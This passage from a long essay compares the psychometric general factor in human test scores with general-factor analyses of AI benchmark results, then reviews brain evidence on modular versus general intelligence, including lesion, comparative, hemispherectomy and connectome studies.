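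The formula shows that the first component's share of the variance is mostly the average correlation in another form, so a large share isn't a second piece of evidence. The share also depends on the number of tests. The first component would still account for 25 per cent of the variance in four completely unrelated tests, but only 1 per cent in a hundred. Researchers therefore use parallel analysis, which compares their components with those from random or shuffled data.

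*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Kearns (2025), explains how this method differs from factor analysis, a close relative. A factor model treats each score as a weighted sum of a few underlying factors plus an error specific to that test, such as the effect of a confusingly worded question. Principal components have no separate error term and divide up all the variation, including the noise. The two methods often give similar results, but their percentages are not strictly comparable.

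### A summary or a cause

Researchers use g, the general factor in human test scores, to mean either a statistical summary or a cause. The summary is a weighted average of many scores, while the cause is something in the head that makes those scores rise and fall together. Spearman suggested that this cause was a kind of mental energy, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. Other researchers have proposed a particular brain network.

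According to Krakauer's review, general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate at above 0.95, and g predicts health and success in education and work. These findings, which supporters of a causal g can cite, show that g is a dependable and useful summary. But a consumer price index is also dependable and useful for forecasting, and it doesn't cause prices to rise. Showing that g is a cause would take independent evidence of what it is and how it affects performance.

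*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) draws a related contrast between two theories of measurement. On a causal theory, the thing measured causes the result, as a table's length causes the reading on a ruler, so a test's designers must show that the intended ability causes the answers. On a representational theory, the questions only have to be a fair sample of everything the ability covers. Federiakin thinks that the makers of AI benchmarks, the standard task sets used to compare models, implicitly follow the representational theory. MMLU, a popular benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics. A high score on it means that a model answered many questions correctly, but doesn't identify what produced those answers.

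### Positive correlations without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, argued for decades that Spearman's pattern could be explained without a general ability. He first made the case in 1916 using dice, and later developed a model in which each test draws on a random selection from a huge number of small elements, which he called bonds. A bond could be an inherited trait, a piece of information or a habit of thought.

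Suppose there are 1,000 elements, each of which varies from person to person independently of the rest, and a person's score on a test is the sum of the elements that the test draws on. One test draws on a share p of the elements and another on a share q. They will have about 1,000pq elements in common, because a random selection of one share overlaps with a random selection of another in proportion to both. The correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

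1,000pq / √(1,000p × 1,000q) = √(pq)

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, the tests draw on 600 and 500 elements and share about 300. The expected correlation is √0.3, or about 0.55. The people in this example have no general ability, only a large collection of unrelated elements that different tests happen to share. Four such tests produce a complete positive manifold:

| | Test A (0.6) | Test B (0.5) | Test C (0.4) | Test D (0.3) |
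|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A (0.6) | 1 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Test B (0.5) | 0.55 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Test C (0.4) | 0.49 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Test D (0.3) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 1 |

The first component of this table explains about 58 per cent of the variance, which is within the usual range for people. The table also passes Spearman's check for a general factor. He multiplied the correlation between A and B by the correlation between C and D, then subtracted the product of the A–C and B–D correlations. If a single factor produces all the correlations, the result should be close to zero. In Thomson's model, each product is the square root of all four shares multiplied together, about 0.19 here, so the difference is zero.

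Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, defends Spearman's general factor. Tredoux argues that if any element can help with any test, then each element is a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has only divided that factor into parts. Tredoux also asks how a mind would know which elements to use. Hard problems have steps that depend on one another, so something has to divide the work and combine the results. Thomson's model contains nothing that does this. Thomson never committed to a view of what the elements physically were.

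Tredoux is right that these elements are not modules, since a module is specialised and any test can draw on any of Thomson's elements. The model therefore describes a mind with many parts, but not specialised ones. But the criticism supports Thomson on the main point, because Tredoux shows that √p in Thomson's model is the same quantity as a test's weight on Spearman's general factor. If the two theories predict the same correlations, correlations alone cannot show which is true.

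Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a quite different explanation in 2006. In their theory, called mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another to grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary learns more from a mathematics lesson, and a child who is good at mathematics picks up more words from a science book. Their equation for the growth of ability i is:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

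Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ is its rate of growth and Kᵢ is the level at which it would stop growing without help. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it, and the sum covers all the other abilities. This help raises the level at which the ability stops growing to Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

With just two abilities and M equal to 0.3 in both directions, a child whose separate limits are 100 for vocabulary and 80 for arithmetic ends up at about 136 and 121. If the limits are unrelated across children and vary equally, the final levels correlate at 2M / (1 + M²), which is 0.6 / 1.09, or 0.55. That is the same correlation as in the Thomson example, although the two abilities share no elements. Testing only adults could not distinguish the two explanations, but a study that followed children over time might, because mutualism implies that the correlations grow stronger as the abilities develop.

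Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they hold that tests correlate because they draw on some of the same processes, but they do not think the overlap is random. Most tests draw on a small group of executive processes, such as holding information in mind and directing attention, and each test also needs specialised processes for words, shapes or numbers. Strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. In a simplified case, someone has a 50 per cent chance of meeting a puzzle's demands on attention and a 90 per cent chance of meeting its demands on spatial skill, so the chance of solving it is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. Perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 50 per cent. The executive processes therefore limit performance on many tests, and g is an index of how well they and the specialised processes work together.

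Kovacs and Conway's account resembles the mixed view that several philosophers of modularity reached, in which a few domain-general subsystems serve all the specialised ones. The executive processes are used across domains, but there are several of them, and none is intelligent alone.

### Factor analyses of AI models

Researchers can run the same calculations on AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Early results differed. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 language models, which they labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, although their small sample gave a poor statistical fit. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample. According to Kearns, they started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates and other unsuitable entries. They got an acceptable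 fit with a general factor, which accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance, and a smaller factor for language and specialised knowledge, but not with the broad abilities that psychologists distinguish in people.

Ilić and Gignac's sample ends in March 2024, but newer analyses have found the same thing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) examined 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a strong positive weight on it.

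A general factor is also useful in practice. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though more than three quarters of the possible scores were missing. They predicted hidden scores best when they described each model with two numbers. One tracked general capability, and the other separated coding and work with long documents from competition mathematics and web research. Five well-chosen benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other scores with a typical error of about four percentage points.

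Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that two components explain over 90 per cent of the variance, but this is weaker evidence than the successful predictions. They could calculate it only for parts of the table with no gaps. One part had 42 models but only four benchmarks, and another had 13 benchmarks but only six models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so it is not very surprising that two of those ways cover most of the differences.

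A single component can account for most of the variance in scores even when the tasks cover a narrow range. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) analyses 10 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and finds that the first component explains 95 per cent of the variance. This is higher than the figures from much more varied benchmarks, but skill at cybersecurity alone is not general intelligence.

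The results also depend on which tests are in the set. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. But one of the three, a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing picture in a grid, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Ten models are too few to draw firm conclusions from one correlation. Still, a general factor calculated from mostly text benchmarks might look less general if half of them were visual puzzles.

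The same study includes an example of similar scores with different causes. In one test, people and models searched for tokens hidden in boxes. People did nearly perfectly when they had a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. Several models had the full record and still failed because they could not use it. GPT-5's score on one version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description to the picture, although the description contained no new information.

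### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer asked whether the general factor in AI has changed over time. His table covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with 42 per cent of the scores present. For eight benchmarks he had enough data to calculate all 28 correlations, and every one was positive, with an average of 0.82. He then divided the models by release date and analysed four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

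| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers first improved all of the models' abilities together by training larger networks on more text. They then began to specialise. From September 2024 they released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These did particularly well at hard mathematics and science. Krakauer compares the result to Minsky's society of mind.

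The fall to 64 per cent is the most striking but least reliable figure in the table. Krakauer warns that four models on four benchmarks are too few for a statistical test, so the figure only describes those four models. The decline between the two middle periods is better supported. With a fifth benchmark of difficult science questions, the share fell from 92 to 77 per cent, and the first component was statistically significant in both periods. But each period included only seven models, and one or two unusual ones could account for much of the change. None of Krakauer's analyses found a statistically significant second component.

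Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores on these five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But the subtraction would produce most of this result even if no skill came at the expense of another. Because the five benchmarks had almost equal weights, each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero must have an average correlation of −0.25.

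Competition mathematics still correlated with difficult science, at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming, at 0.53, which suggests two clusters of skills beneath the general factor. However, the correlation between competition mathematics and science dropped from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two middle periods. A lasting division inside the models should have produced a steadier correlation, so the cluster may reflect more which models developers happened to release.

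### Other reasons for scores to rise together

The research group Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. A rank correlation compares only the order in which two benchmarks place the models, not the gaps between their scores. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This small difference is weaker evidence for a general ability than it looks, because the correlations depend heavily on which models are compared, as Epoch AI warns. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will come in the same order on almost any test.

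Age differences among children have the same effect. In a group aged 4 to 16, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. In one of Spearman's experiments, the ability to tell sensations apart appeared to correlate negatively with intelligence (−0.39 after he corrected for measurement error). When he also removed the effect of age, the correlation became +0.41. He considered the experiment too small to prove anything, but he learned from it how misleading an irrelevant factor can be.

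Krakauer removed the effect of release date by estimating the trend on each benchmark and keeping only how far each model scored above or below it. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variation in scores. With its effect removed, the first component's share of the variation across the five benchmarks fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Release date therefore makes the general factor look stronger than it is, but accounts for only part of it.

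Another candidate is size, since models with more weights tend to do better at everything. Kearns studied 19 reasoning and language tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64, which dropped to 0.48 after he removed the effect of size. The amount of computation used in training has a similar influence. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that models on a public leaderboard score higher on the first component as training computation increases, while the second and third components hardly change. The extra computation might be improving either one general ability or many separate ones.

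Kearns also shows that the number of factors can depend on how researchers treat the scores. An ordinary factor model of his data had one dominant factor, with 72 per cent of the shared variance. His preferred model had two large factors, with 41 and 36 per cent. It allowed for size and also rescaled the scores, so that a gain from 98 to 99 per cent counted for more than a gain from 50 to 51. The rescaling must have caused most of the change, because when he rescaled the scores without allowing for size, he again got two large factors, with 41 and 37 per cent. Kearns, however, presents the result as a benefit of taking size into account. Neither the original scores nor the rescaled ones are uniquely correct.

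Training data can also make scores rise together. Developers train their models on largely the same text from the internet. Doubling the amount of text adds more chemistry, law and French all at once, so a model may improve in all three even if it learns each one separately. The text may also include the benchmark questions. Developers often train specifically for the tests on which they expect customers to compare models, whereas human test-takers don't usually work to raise all of their scores at the same time.

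Saturated benchmarks cause the opposite error, making the general factor look weaker than it is. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum, so the differences between them are mostly luck. Luck on one benchmark does not correlate with luck on another, so scores correlate less across benchmarks. This might explain part of the decline Krakauer found, since by late 2024 the leading models had little room to improve on some of his four benchmarks. Researchers can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but then they are no longer comparing new models with old ones on the same tests.

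### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the general factor in AI. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise or lower that ability, and raising it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one independently. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all the abilities.

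AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else. By contrast, early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they did better than specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch AI's analysis found a first component that accounted for about half of the variance and a second that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second component were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on coding, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as weak evidence for the contingent world. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers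 spend on training material for particular industries, though even that spending might produce skills that carry over to other tasks.

A better test would use a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer had prepared for. If models' scores on it still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they cannot tell which skills are unusual for it.

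Even a clear result would not show how many parts a model has. The deep and contingent worlds differ in whether improvement at one task carries over to others. In a deep world, a model might still consist of many specialised groups of neurons that all benefit from a larger network. In a contingent world, developers might have to pay for training in chemistry and law separately, and the model might still store both in the same neurons. To remove the chemistry without damaging the law, someone would need to know how the model stores them, which they could not learn from what each had cost to train.

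### Why scores cannot reveal the parts

The positive manifold counts against a mind made of completely isolated modules. If abilities had no components in common, did not help one another, and were not affected by shared influences such as age, schooling or the size of a training budget, their scores would not correlate. Most defenders of modularity, however, allow modules to share components or exchange information.

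The method itself is also a problem, because factor analysis works on differences between test-takers, which don't by themselves show how many parts each mind has. Suppose an office tests 100 computers on video editing, spreadsheets and games. The newer and more expensive machines do better at all three, and a single factor explains most of the variation. But every machine contains a processor, a memory and a graphics card, which anyone can take out and replace. The factor reflects how much the manufacturers spent on each machine, since the better machines have better versions of every part.

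The method can also miss a part that is general. If all 100 computers had the same processor, every task would use it, but it would contribute nothing to the differences between machines, so no factor would correspond to it. Similarly, every model in a benchmark table might contain the same general reasoning mechanism, and the first component might reflect only how much each model had memorised.

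An AI's test scores sometimes do not show what kind of system was tested. When GPT-5 consisted of a router and two main models, a benchmark table could still list a single score for it. Krakauer points out that models increasingly work with tools such as search engines and programs that run code, so a score may belong to a whole product rather than to its neural network alone. A single network and a product with a dozen components could have identical scores on every benchmark. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to inspect their internal structure, or disable one component and see which scores fell.

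## Evidence from evolved brains

Researchers cannot tell from test scores how many parts produced them, but they can get other evidence from brains. They can compare brains across species, record what people lose after a brain injury, and use scanners to trace how the regions of a healthy brain connect. In this section, the components are regions and networks inside one brain, comparable to groups of neurons inside one model.

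### The triune brain

In the 1960s the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that people have three brains, which evolution added one on top of another. The oldest, which he traced to reptiles, handled movement and basic life functions. Early mammals added a limbic system for emotion, and later mammals added a large cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, for reasoning. MacLean compared the result to "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory. If he had been right, removing the newest brain might have left a complete older one working.

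Neuroscientists have since rejected this "triune brain". *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) explains that all vertebrates share the same basic brain regions and differ mainly in how large each one is. It compares the human brain to an elephant's trunk, which is a snout with unusual proportions rather than a new organ. According to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*, the basal ganglia, which MacLean assigned to the reptile layer, already existed in the earliest jawed fish. Reptiles also have a counterpart of the cortex. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, report that introductory psychology textbooks still repeat the belief that new structures piled up over old ones, although neurobiologists discredited it long ago.

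The three layers do not have separate jobs either. The hippocampus belongs to MacLean's emotional layer, but it is best known for its role in memory. During an emotional response, the cortex and brainstem are active as well as the limbic regions. Steffen and colleagues conclude that the brain has no purely emotional or purely cognitive circuits.

That conclusion is compatible with considerable specialisation. Damage to the visual cortex causes blindness, and damage to both hippocampi causes severe amnesia, so these regions clearly do different things. The evidence rules out only MacLean's idea that the brain's parts can be separated in order of evolutionary age.

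### Whether regions grow separately or together

Carruthers's evolutionary argument for a modular mind requires that evolution can change one part without changing the rest. Biologists have tested something close to this by measuring brain regions in many species.

Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington reported in 1995 that the size of a mammal's whole brain predicts the size of nearly every brain region, with the main exception being the regions that handle smell. Their data covered 131 species, and a single factor explained more than 96 per cent of the variation. Finlay and Darlington explained the pattern by the order in which brain cells form, which is much the same in all mammals. Cells that will become neurons keep dividing until their region is due to form, so regions that form later have had more rounds of division.

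In an invented example, the cells that form an early region double 10 times and those that form a late region double 15 times. If the species evolves a development period that is a fifth longer, the cells double 12 and 18 times instead. The early region becomes four times as large (2²) and the late region eight times as large (2³). Because the cortex forms late, this theory implies that people may have a huge cortex largely because they have a huge brain, rather than because evolution enlarged the cortex separately.

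Robert Barton and Paul Harvey argued in 2000 for the opposing view, called mosaic evolution. They found that strongly connected brain regions tend to change size together, even after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. Primates also have a much larger cortex, relative to their other brain regions, than insect-eating mammals such as shrews. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* likewise describes a brain layout common to vertebrates in which regions can change in different ways, as the retina did in animals that needed sharper sight.

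Mosaic evolution can be substantial even if overall brain size explains 96 per cent of the variation in the size of brain regions. Researchers compare sizes on a logarithmic scale, across species ranging from shrews to people. Suppose that each unit on this scale is a tenfold difference, that overall brain size gives the regions a standard deviation of 1, and that independent changes add a standard deviation of 0.2. Overall size then explains 1 / (1 + 0.04), or 96 per cent, of the variation. Yet in about one species in twenty, a given region would be more than 2.5 times larger or smaller than predicted, which could matter a great deal to the animal. Both camps can therefore be right, because development can tie the regions together loosely while selection still alters some more than others.

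### General intelligence in other species

In their review *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik concluded that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with a general factor like the one in human test scores. Such a factor in other animals would count against the idea that general intelligence is a single capacity that came with the human brain.

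In one of the best-known studies, a 2003 experiment, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five different learning tasks. A single factor explained 38 per cent of the variation in performance, which is close to the usual human figure. But a single factor would explain 20 per cent even if the five tasks were unrelated. If every pair of tasks had the same correlation, that correlation would need to be only about 0.22 to produce the 38 per cent.

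Studies conflict on whether chimpanzees have a general factor of intelligence. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees in 2010 and found separate factors, including one for spatial tasks, but no general one. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues gave much the same tests to 99 chimpanzees, found a general component, and estimated that genes accounted for about half of the variation in it. Tests on animals are also hard to interpret, because a hungry or bold animal may do better at every task that offers food.

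Burkart and her colleagues allowed for specialised modules alongside a general reasoning ability in animals. They distinguished primary modules, which develop automatically with fixed content, from secondary modules, which an animal builds by learning something until it becomes automatic. Reading is a human example of a secondary module. People have to learn to read, but a fluent reader cannot look at a familiar word without reading it, and Fodor counted this kind of involuntary processing as one of the marks of a module. A general ability to learn could therefore produce a mind with many specialised parts.

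In a commentary printed alongside the review, David Shuker and four colleagues objected that a general factor is a statistical abstraction and does not support conclusions about how a mind works or how it evolved. In another, Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea asked whether the animal tests all measure one simple ability, how fast an animal learns by association. Both objections have merit, and Burkart and her colleagues themselves wanted further tests, especially in primates, before anyone equated the factor with general intelligence. The animal findings still make it less likely that the correlations in human scores depend on something unique to people, such as language or schooling.

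### Taking the newest part away

Experimenters have removed the entire cortex from rats and cats, the closest anyone has come to removing MacLean's top layer. The rats recover surprisingly well. They walk, swim, groom, play and mate, and females can raise their young. Cats that lost their cortex as kittens could navigate by sight and learned to distinguish visual patterns in a maze.

The losses from removing the cortex become obvious in harder tasks. Ian Whishaw and Bryan Kolb reported in 1984 that rats without a cortex could learn to swim to a platform marked by a visible cue, but not to find a hidden platform from its position relative to the surroundings.

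However, these animals differ from the ancestors of mammals, which had complete brains that included a forerunner of the cortex. A rat's brainstem also evolved alongside a mammalian cortex and normally receives constant signals from it.

An experiment that James Sprague published in 1966 shows that the abilities lost when part of a brain is removed can be a misleading guide to what that part does. He removed the visual areas of the cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats stopped responding to anything in the opposite half of their field of view. He then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps to direct the eyes, on the other side. This partly restored their responses. The usual explanation is that the loss of the cortex had allowed one colliculus to suppress the other, which could still support the responses once the suppression ended.

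People depend on their cortex far more than rats do. An adult whose cortex has mostly stopped working may breathe, sleep and wake, but typically shows no sign of awareness. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker has described children born with almost no cortex who smiled, laughed and responded to their surroundings, though they never learned to speak and needed constant care. The human brainstem can keep a body alive with help, but it does not enable a person to function independently as an ancestral animal did.

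Childhood surgery for severe epilepsy gives a more encouraging result. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere, which usually leaves children with a weak hand and the loss of half their field of vision. In a 2004 study, Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues followed 71 such children. Of the 53 with IQ scores from before and after surgery, 34 had scores that changed by less than 15 points, 11 had larger drops and 8 had larger gains.

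Even abilities that normally favour one hemisphere can survive its loss. The left hemisphere usually leads in recognising words and the right in recognising faces. In a 2022 study, Michael Granovetter and colleagues found that people with only one hemisphere averaged above 80 per cent correct on both tasks, whichever hemisphere they had kept, although they did worse than people with two. In a 2019 study, Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. The remaining hemisphere contained the usual brain networks, with stronger connections between them than in other people.

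This is possible because the hemispheres have nearly the same set of regions, which provides some redundancy, and because a young brain can reassign work. An adult who loses the left hemisphere usually loses most of their speech, because the right one did not learn it in childhood. The children's disease may also have begun shifting work to the other hemisphere years before the operation. Their brains therefore developed a new arrangement rather than returning to an earlier one, and this took time and a lot of healthy tissue.

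### The multiple-demand network

Brain damage in adults better shows which regions general problem-solving depends on. Researchers usually test fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems where knowledge helps little. A typical test uses grids of shapes with one missing, like the visual puzzles that researchers gave to AI models.

The Cambridge neuroscientist John Duncan has proposed that fluid intelligence depends on regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, at the front and upper back of the brain, and in the insula, which lies beneath them. He calls these regions the multiple-demand network because they become active during many kinds of difficult task, from holding things in mind to resisting a habitual response.

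Duncan's theory is that the network splits a complex task into simpler parts and focuses on the part that matters at the moment. Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017), in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, tested this with 36 people in a brain scanner. Before each run, participants memorised two or four rules, each pairing a shape with a picture. They then saw a shape, followed by a stream of pictures at one per second, and had to press a key whenever the shape's partner appeared. Only one rule applied at a time, so knowing four rules did not make any single moment more complicated. Even so, people with lower fluid intelligence missed more targets in the four-rule runs, and their multiple-demand regions responded more weakly to the pictures that mattered.

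Mistakes were rare, at 1 to 4 per cent, and a scanner cannot show whether the weak response caused them. The result still fits the theory well. It also suggests that the brain has something like the orchestrator in a team of AI agents, though the brain's version consists of many separate regions.

Lesions provide evidence about causes. In a 2010 study, Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues tested 80 patients with damage to the cortex. Patients who had lost more of the multiple-demand network tended to have lost more fluid intelligence. In a 2018 study of 80 patients, Woolgar and colleagues compared damage to this network with damage to the regions that respond specifically to language. Multiple-demand damage predicted loss of fluid intelligence but not difficulty in producing words, while damage to the language regions predicted the reverse.

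That double dissociation is a problem for Carruthers's proposal that language combines thoughts from different modules. If language did this whenever people reason, damage to the language regions should also have harmed performance on unfamiliar problems. Carruthers could reply that puzzles made of shapes require little combining of ideas from different subjects.

### Evidence against the network from 227 patients

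Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, reached a different conclusion with a larger sample. They gave 227 patients and 165 healthy people a 12-question version of the missing-figure test. Each patient had damage on one side of the brain from a stroke, a tumour or a similar cause, and the damage was either mostly inside or mostly outside the frontal lobe.

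| Group | People | Average correct out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 165 | 8.67 |
| Left frontal damage | 69 | 7.71 |
| Right frontal damage | 77 | 6.49 |
| Left damage elsewhere | 39 | 8.00 |
| Right damage elsewhere | 42 | 8.14 |

After allowing for age and estimated earlier ability, only the two frontal groups scored significantly below healthy people, and those with right-sided damage did worse than those with left-sided damage. Damage to the parietal lobe, which is part of Duncan's network, seemed to matter little. In Woolgar's 2010 study, multiple-demand damage correlated strongly with fluid intelligence (−0.65) in the few parietal patients. Cipolotti and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) in 20 patients with damage to one parietal lobe. They point out that in Woolgar's 44 patients with purely frontal damage, the link disappeared after allowing for damage outside the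 network.

Their direct test of the network is much weaker. Scans were available for 176 patients, and 153 of them had some multiple-demand damage, which left only 23 for comparison. The two groups did not differ significantly, but by a rough calculation, a comparison of groups this size would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 points or more. That is almost as large as the 1.6-point gap between frontal patients and healthy people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

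Cipolotti and colleagues also measured multiple-demand damage, but as a share of each patient's total damage. A lesion of 2 cubic centimetres entirely inside the network counts as 100 per cent, while a lesion of 60 cubic centimetres half inside it counts as 50 per cent, despite destroying fifteen times as much of the network. Unsurprisingly, this measure did not predict scores. In a separate analysis of the network's individual pieces, damage to one piece on the right side did predict lower scores.

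The choice of patients may also have affected the contrast between left-sided and right-sided damage. The researchers excluded people with serious language problems, who are more likely to have extensive damage on the left. This made the test fairer, but it removed some of the patients whom left-sided damage might have harmed most.

Cipolotti and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out Duncan's theory. The right frontal regions they identify and Duncan's network both include parts of the lateral frontal cortex, so the disagreement is mainly about how much the rest of the network contributes. Their finding that frontal damage matters more than damage elsewhere is well supported. But patients with right frontal damage still answered more than half of the questions correctly, so the study found no region where damage eliminated fluid intelligence.

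Their answers also suggest that the test measures more than one thing. Left and right frontal patients differed most on three questions of medium difficulty, in which a visible pattern progresses across the grid, and least on harder questions that involve adding or subtracting parts of figures. The evidence is weak because there were so few questions, but it suggests that people use different components for puzzles that look much alike.

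Everyday competence requires more than fluid intelligence. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal damage who did well on most standard tests but very badly when they had to run several errands in a street of shops. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) studied this kind of problem in 32 patients. In one task, the patients imagined they were at a job interview in a hotel. They had nine minutes for three sorting jobs, such as putting name tags in alphabetical order, and had to divide their time equally among them, although they could not finish any.

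Many patients managed their time badly, and neither their loss of fluid intelligence nor the amount of damage to the multiple-demand network explained this. They also had trouble with two other new tests, of everyday decisions and of switching between tasks, but difficulty with one test did not strongly predict difficulty with another. Smith and colleagues suggest that lifelike tasks combine so many interacting components that damage almost anywhere in the brain can disrupt them. The sample was small, but the researchers who reported this limit on the network's role included Duncan, its proponent. The result also gives some support to the view that broad competence is a joint product, because the network may help with nearly everything and still not be enough for an ordinary working day.

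### Scans of healthy brains

Brain scans allow much larger studies because they do not need patients. Most of the recent ones examine the connectome, a map of the connections between brain regions. A structural connectome shows the physical fibres between regions, which researchers infer from how water moves through brain tissue. A functional connectome shows which regions become more and less active at the same time, usually while the person lies still with no task to do. Two regions can be active together without a direct fibre between them.

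Researchers then summarise each map. Global efficiency, for instance, measures how short the routes between regions are:

E = average of 1/d over all pairs of regions

where d is the length of the shortest route between a pair. If three regions form a chain, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, and the efficiency is (1 + 1 + ½) / 3, or 0.83. A direct link between the two ends would raise it to 1. A "small-world" network combines tight local clusters with short routes across the whole.

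In *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome*, Wilcox, Hemmatian and colleagues (2026) tested the theory that g comes from how the entire brain is organised. They studied 831 young adults and combined both kinds of map, using each person's brain activity to estimate how much information the physical connections could carry. The team checked the results in another 145 people, according to Petrova (2026) in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*. Connections across the whole brain predicted g better than any single network. People with higher scores had more small-world brains, and many of the most useful connections were weak and long.

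Molloy, Taxali and colleagues (2025), in *Regional, But Not Brain-Wide, Graph Theoretic Metrics*, found almost the opposite in samples of 5,937 children and 847 adults (sample sizes from Petrova (2026), *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*). They used only resting brain activity and calculated nine whole-brain measures, including efficiency and small-worldness. None was meaningfully related to general ability, and neither was the combination of all nine. But 15 of the 16 measures of individual regions did predict it in the children, and the patterns largely reappeared in the adults.

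These findings are less contradictory than they sound, because opposite effects in different regions can cancel out in an average over the whole brain. Higher scores went with stronger links to a region's own network in the temporal poles and the cerebellum, but with weaker ones in the striatum, deep inside the brain. The conflict over small-worldness is harder to explain, because both teams studied adults from the same collection of scans, the Human Connectome Project. The disagreement most likely comes from how they built their maps, since one team included physical fibres and the other did not.

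*General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, mapped only the physical fibres in the brains of 38,824 adults. It found small links between g and whole-brain measures. For the number of fibre paths that software traced between regions, the typical association with g was 0.18, which corresponds to about 3 per cent of the differences between people.

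Brain size could account for all of that. Brain volume correlates at about 0.3 with g and at 0.80 with the number of traced paths. If the paths mattered only because larger brains have more of them, their number would correlate with g at about 0.3 × 0.80, or 0.24, which is more than the study observed. When Buchanan and colleagues corrected for the size of each region, the average regional association fell from 0.10 to 0.03. They regard the extra wiring of a large brain as a real advantage rather than a measurement error. Two measures of fibre condition that hardly depend on brain size also correlated with g, though mostly more weakly.

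| Study | People | Type of map | Whole-brain measures and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcox and colleagues | 831 and 145 adults | Fibres and resting activity combined | Linked |
| Molloy and colleagues | 5,937 children and 847 adults | Resting activity | Almost no link |
| Buchanan and colleagues | 38,824 adults | Fibres | Small links, partly due to brain size |

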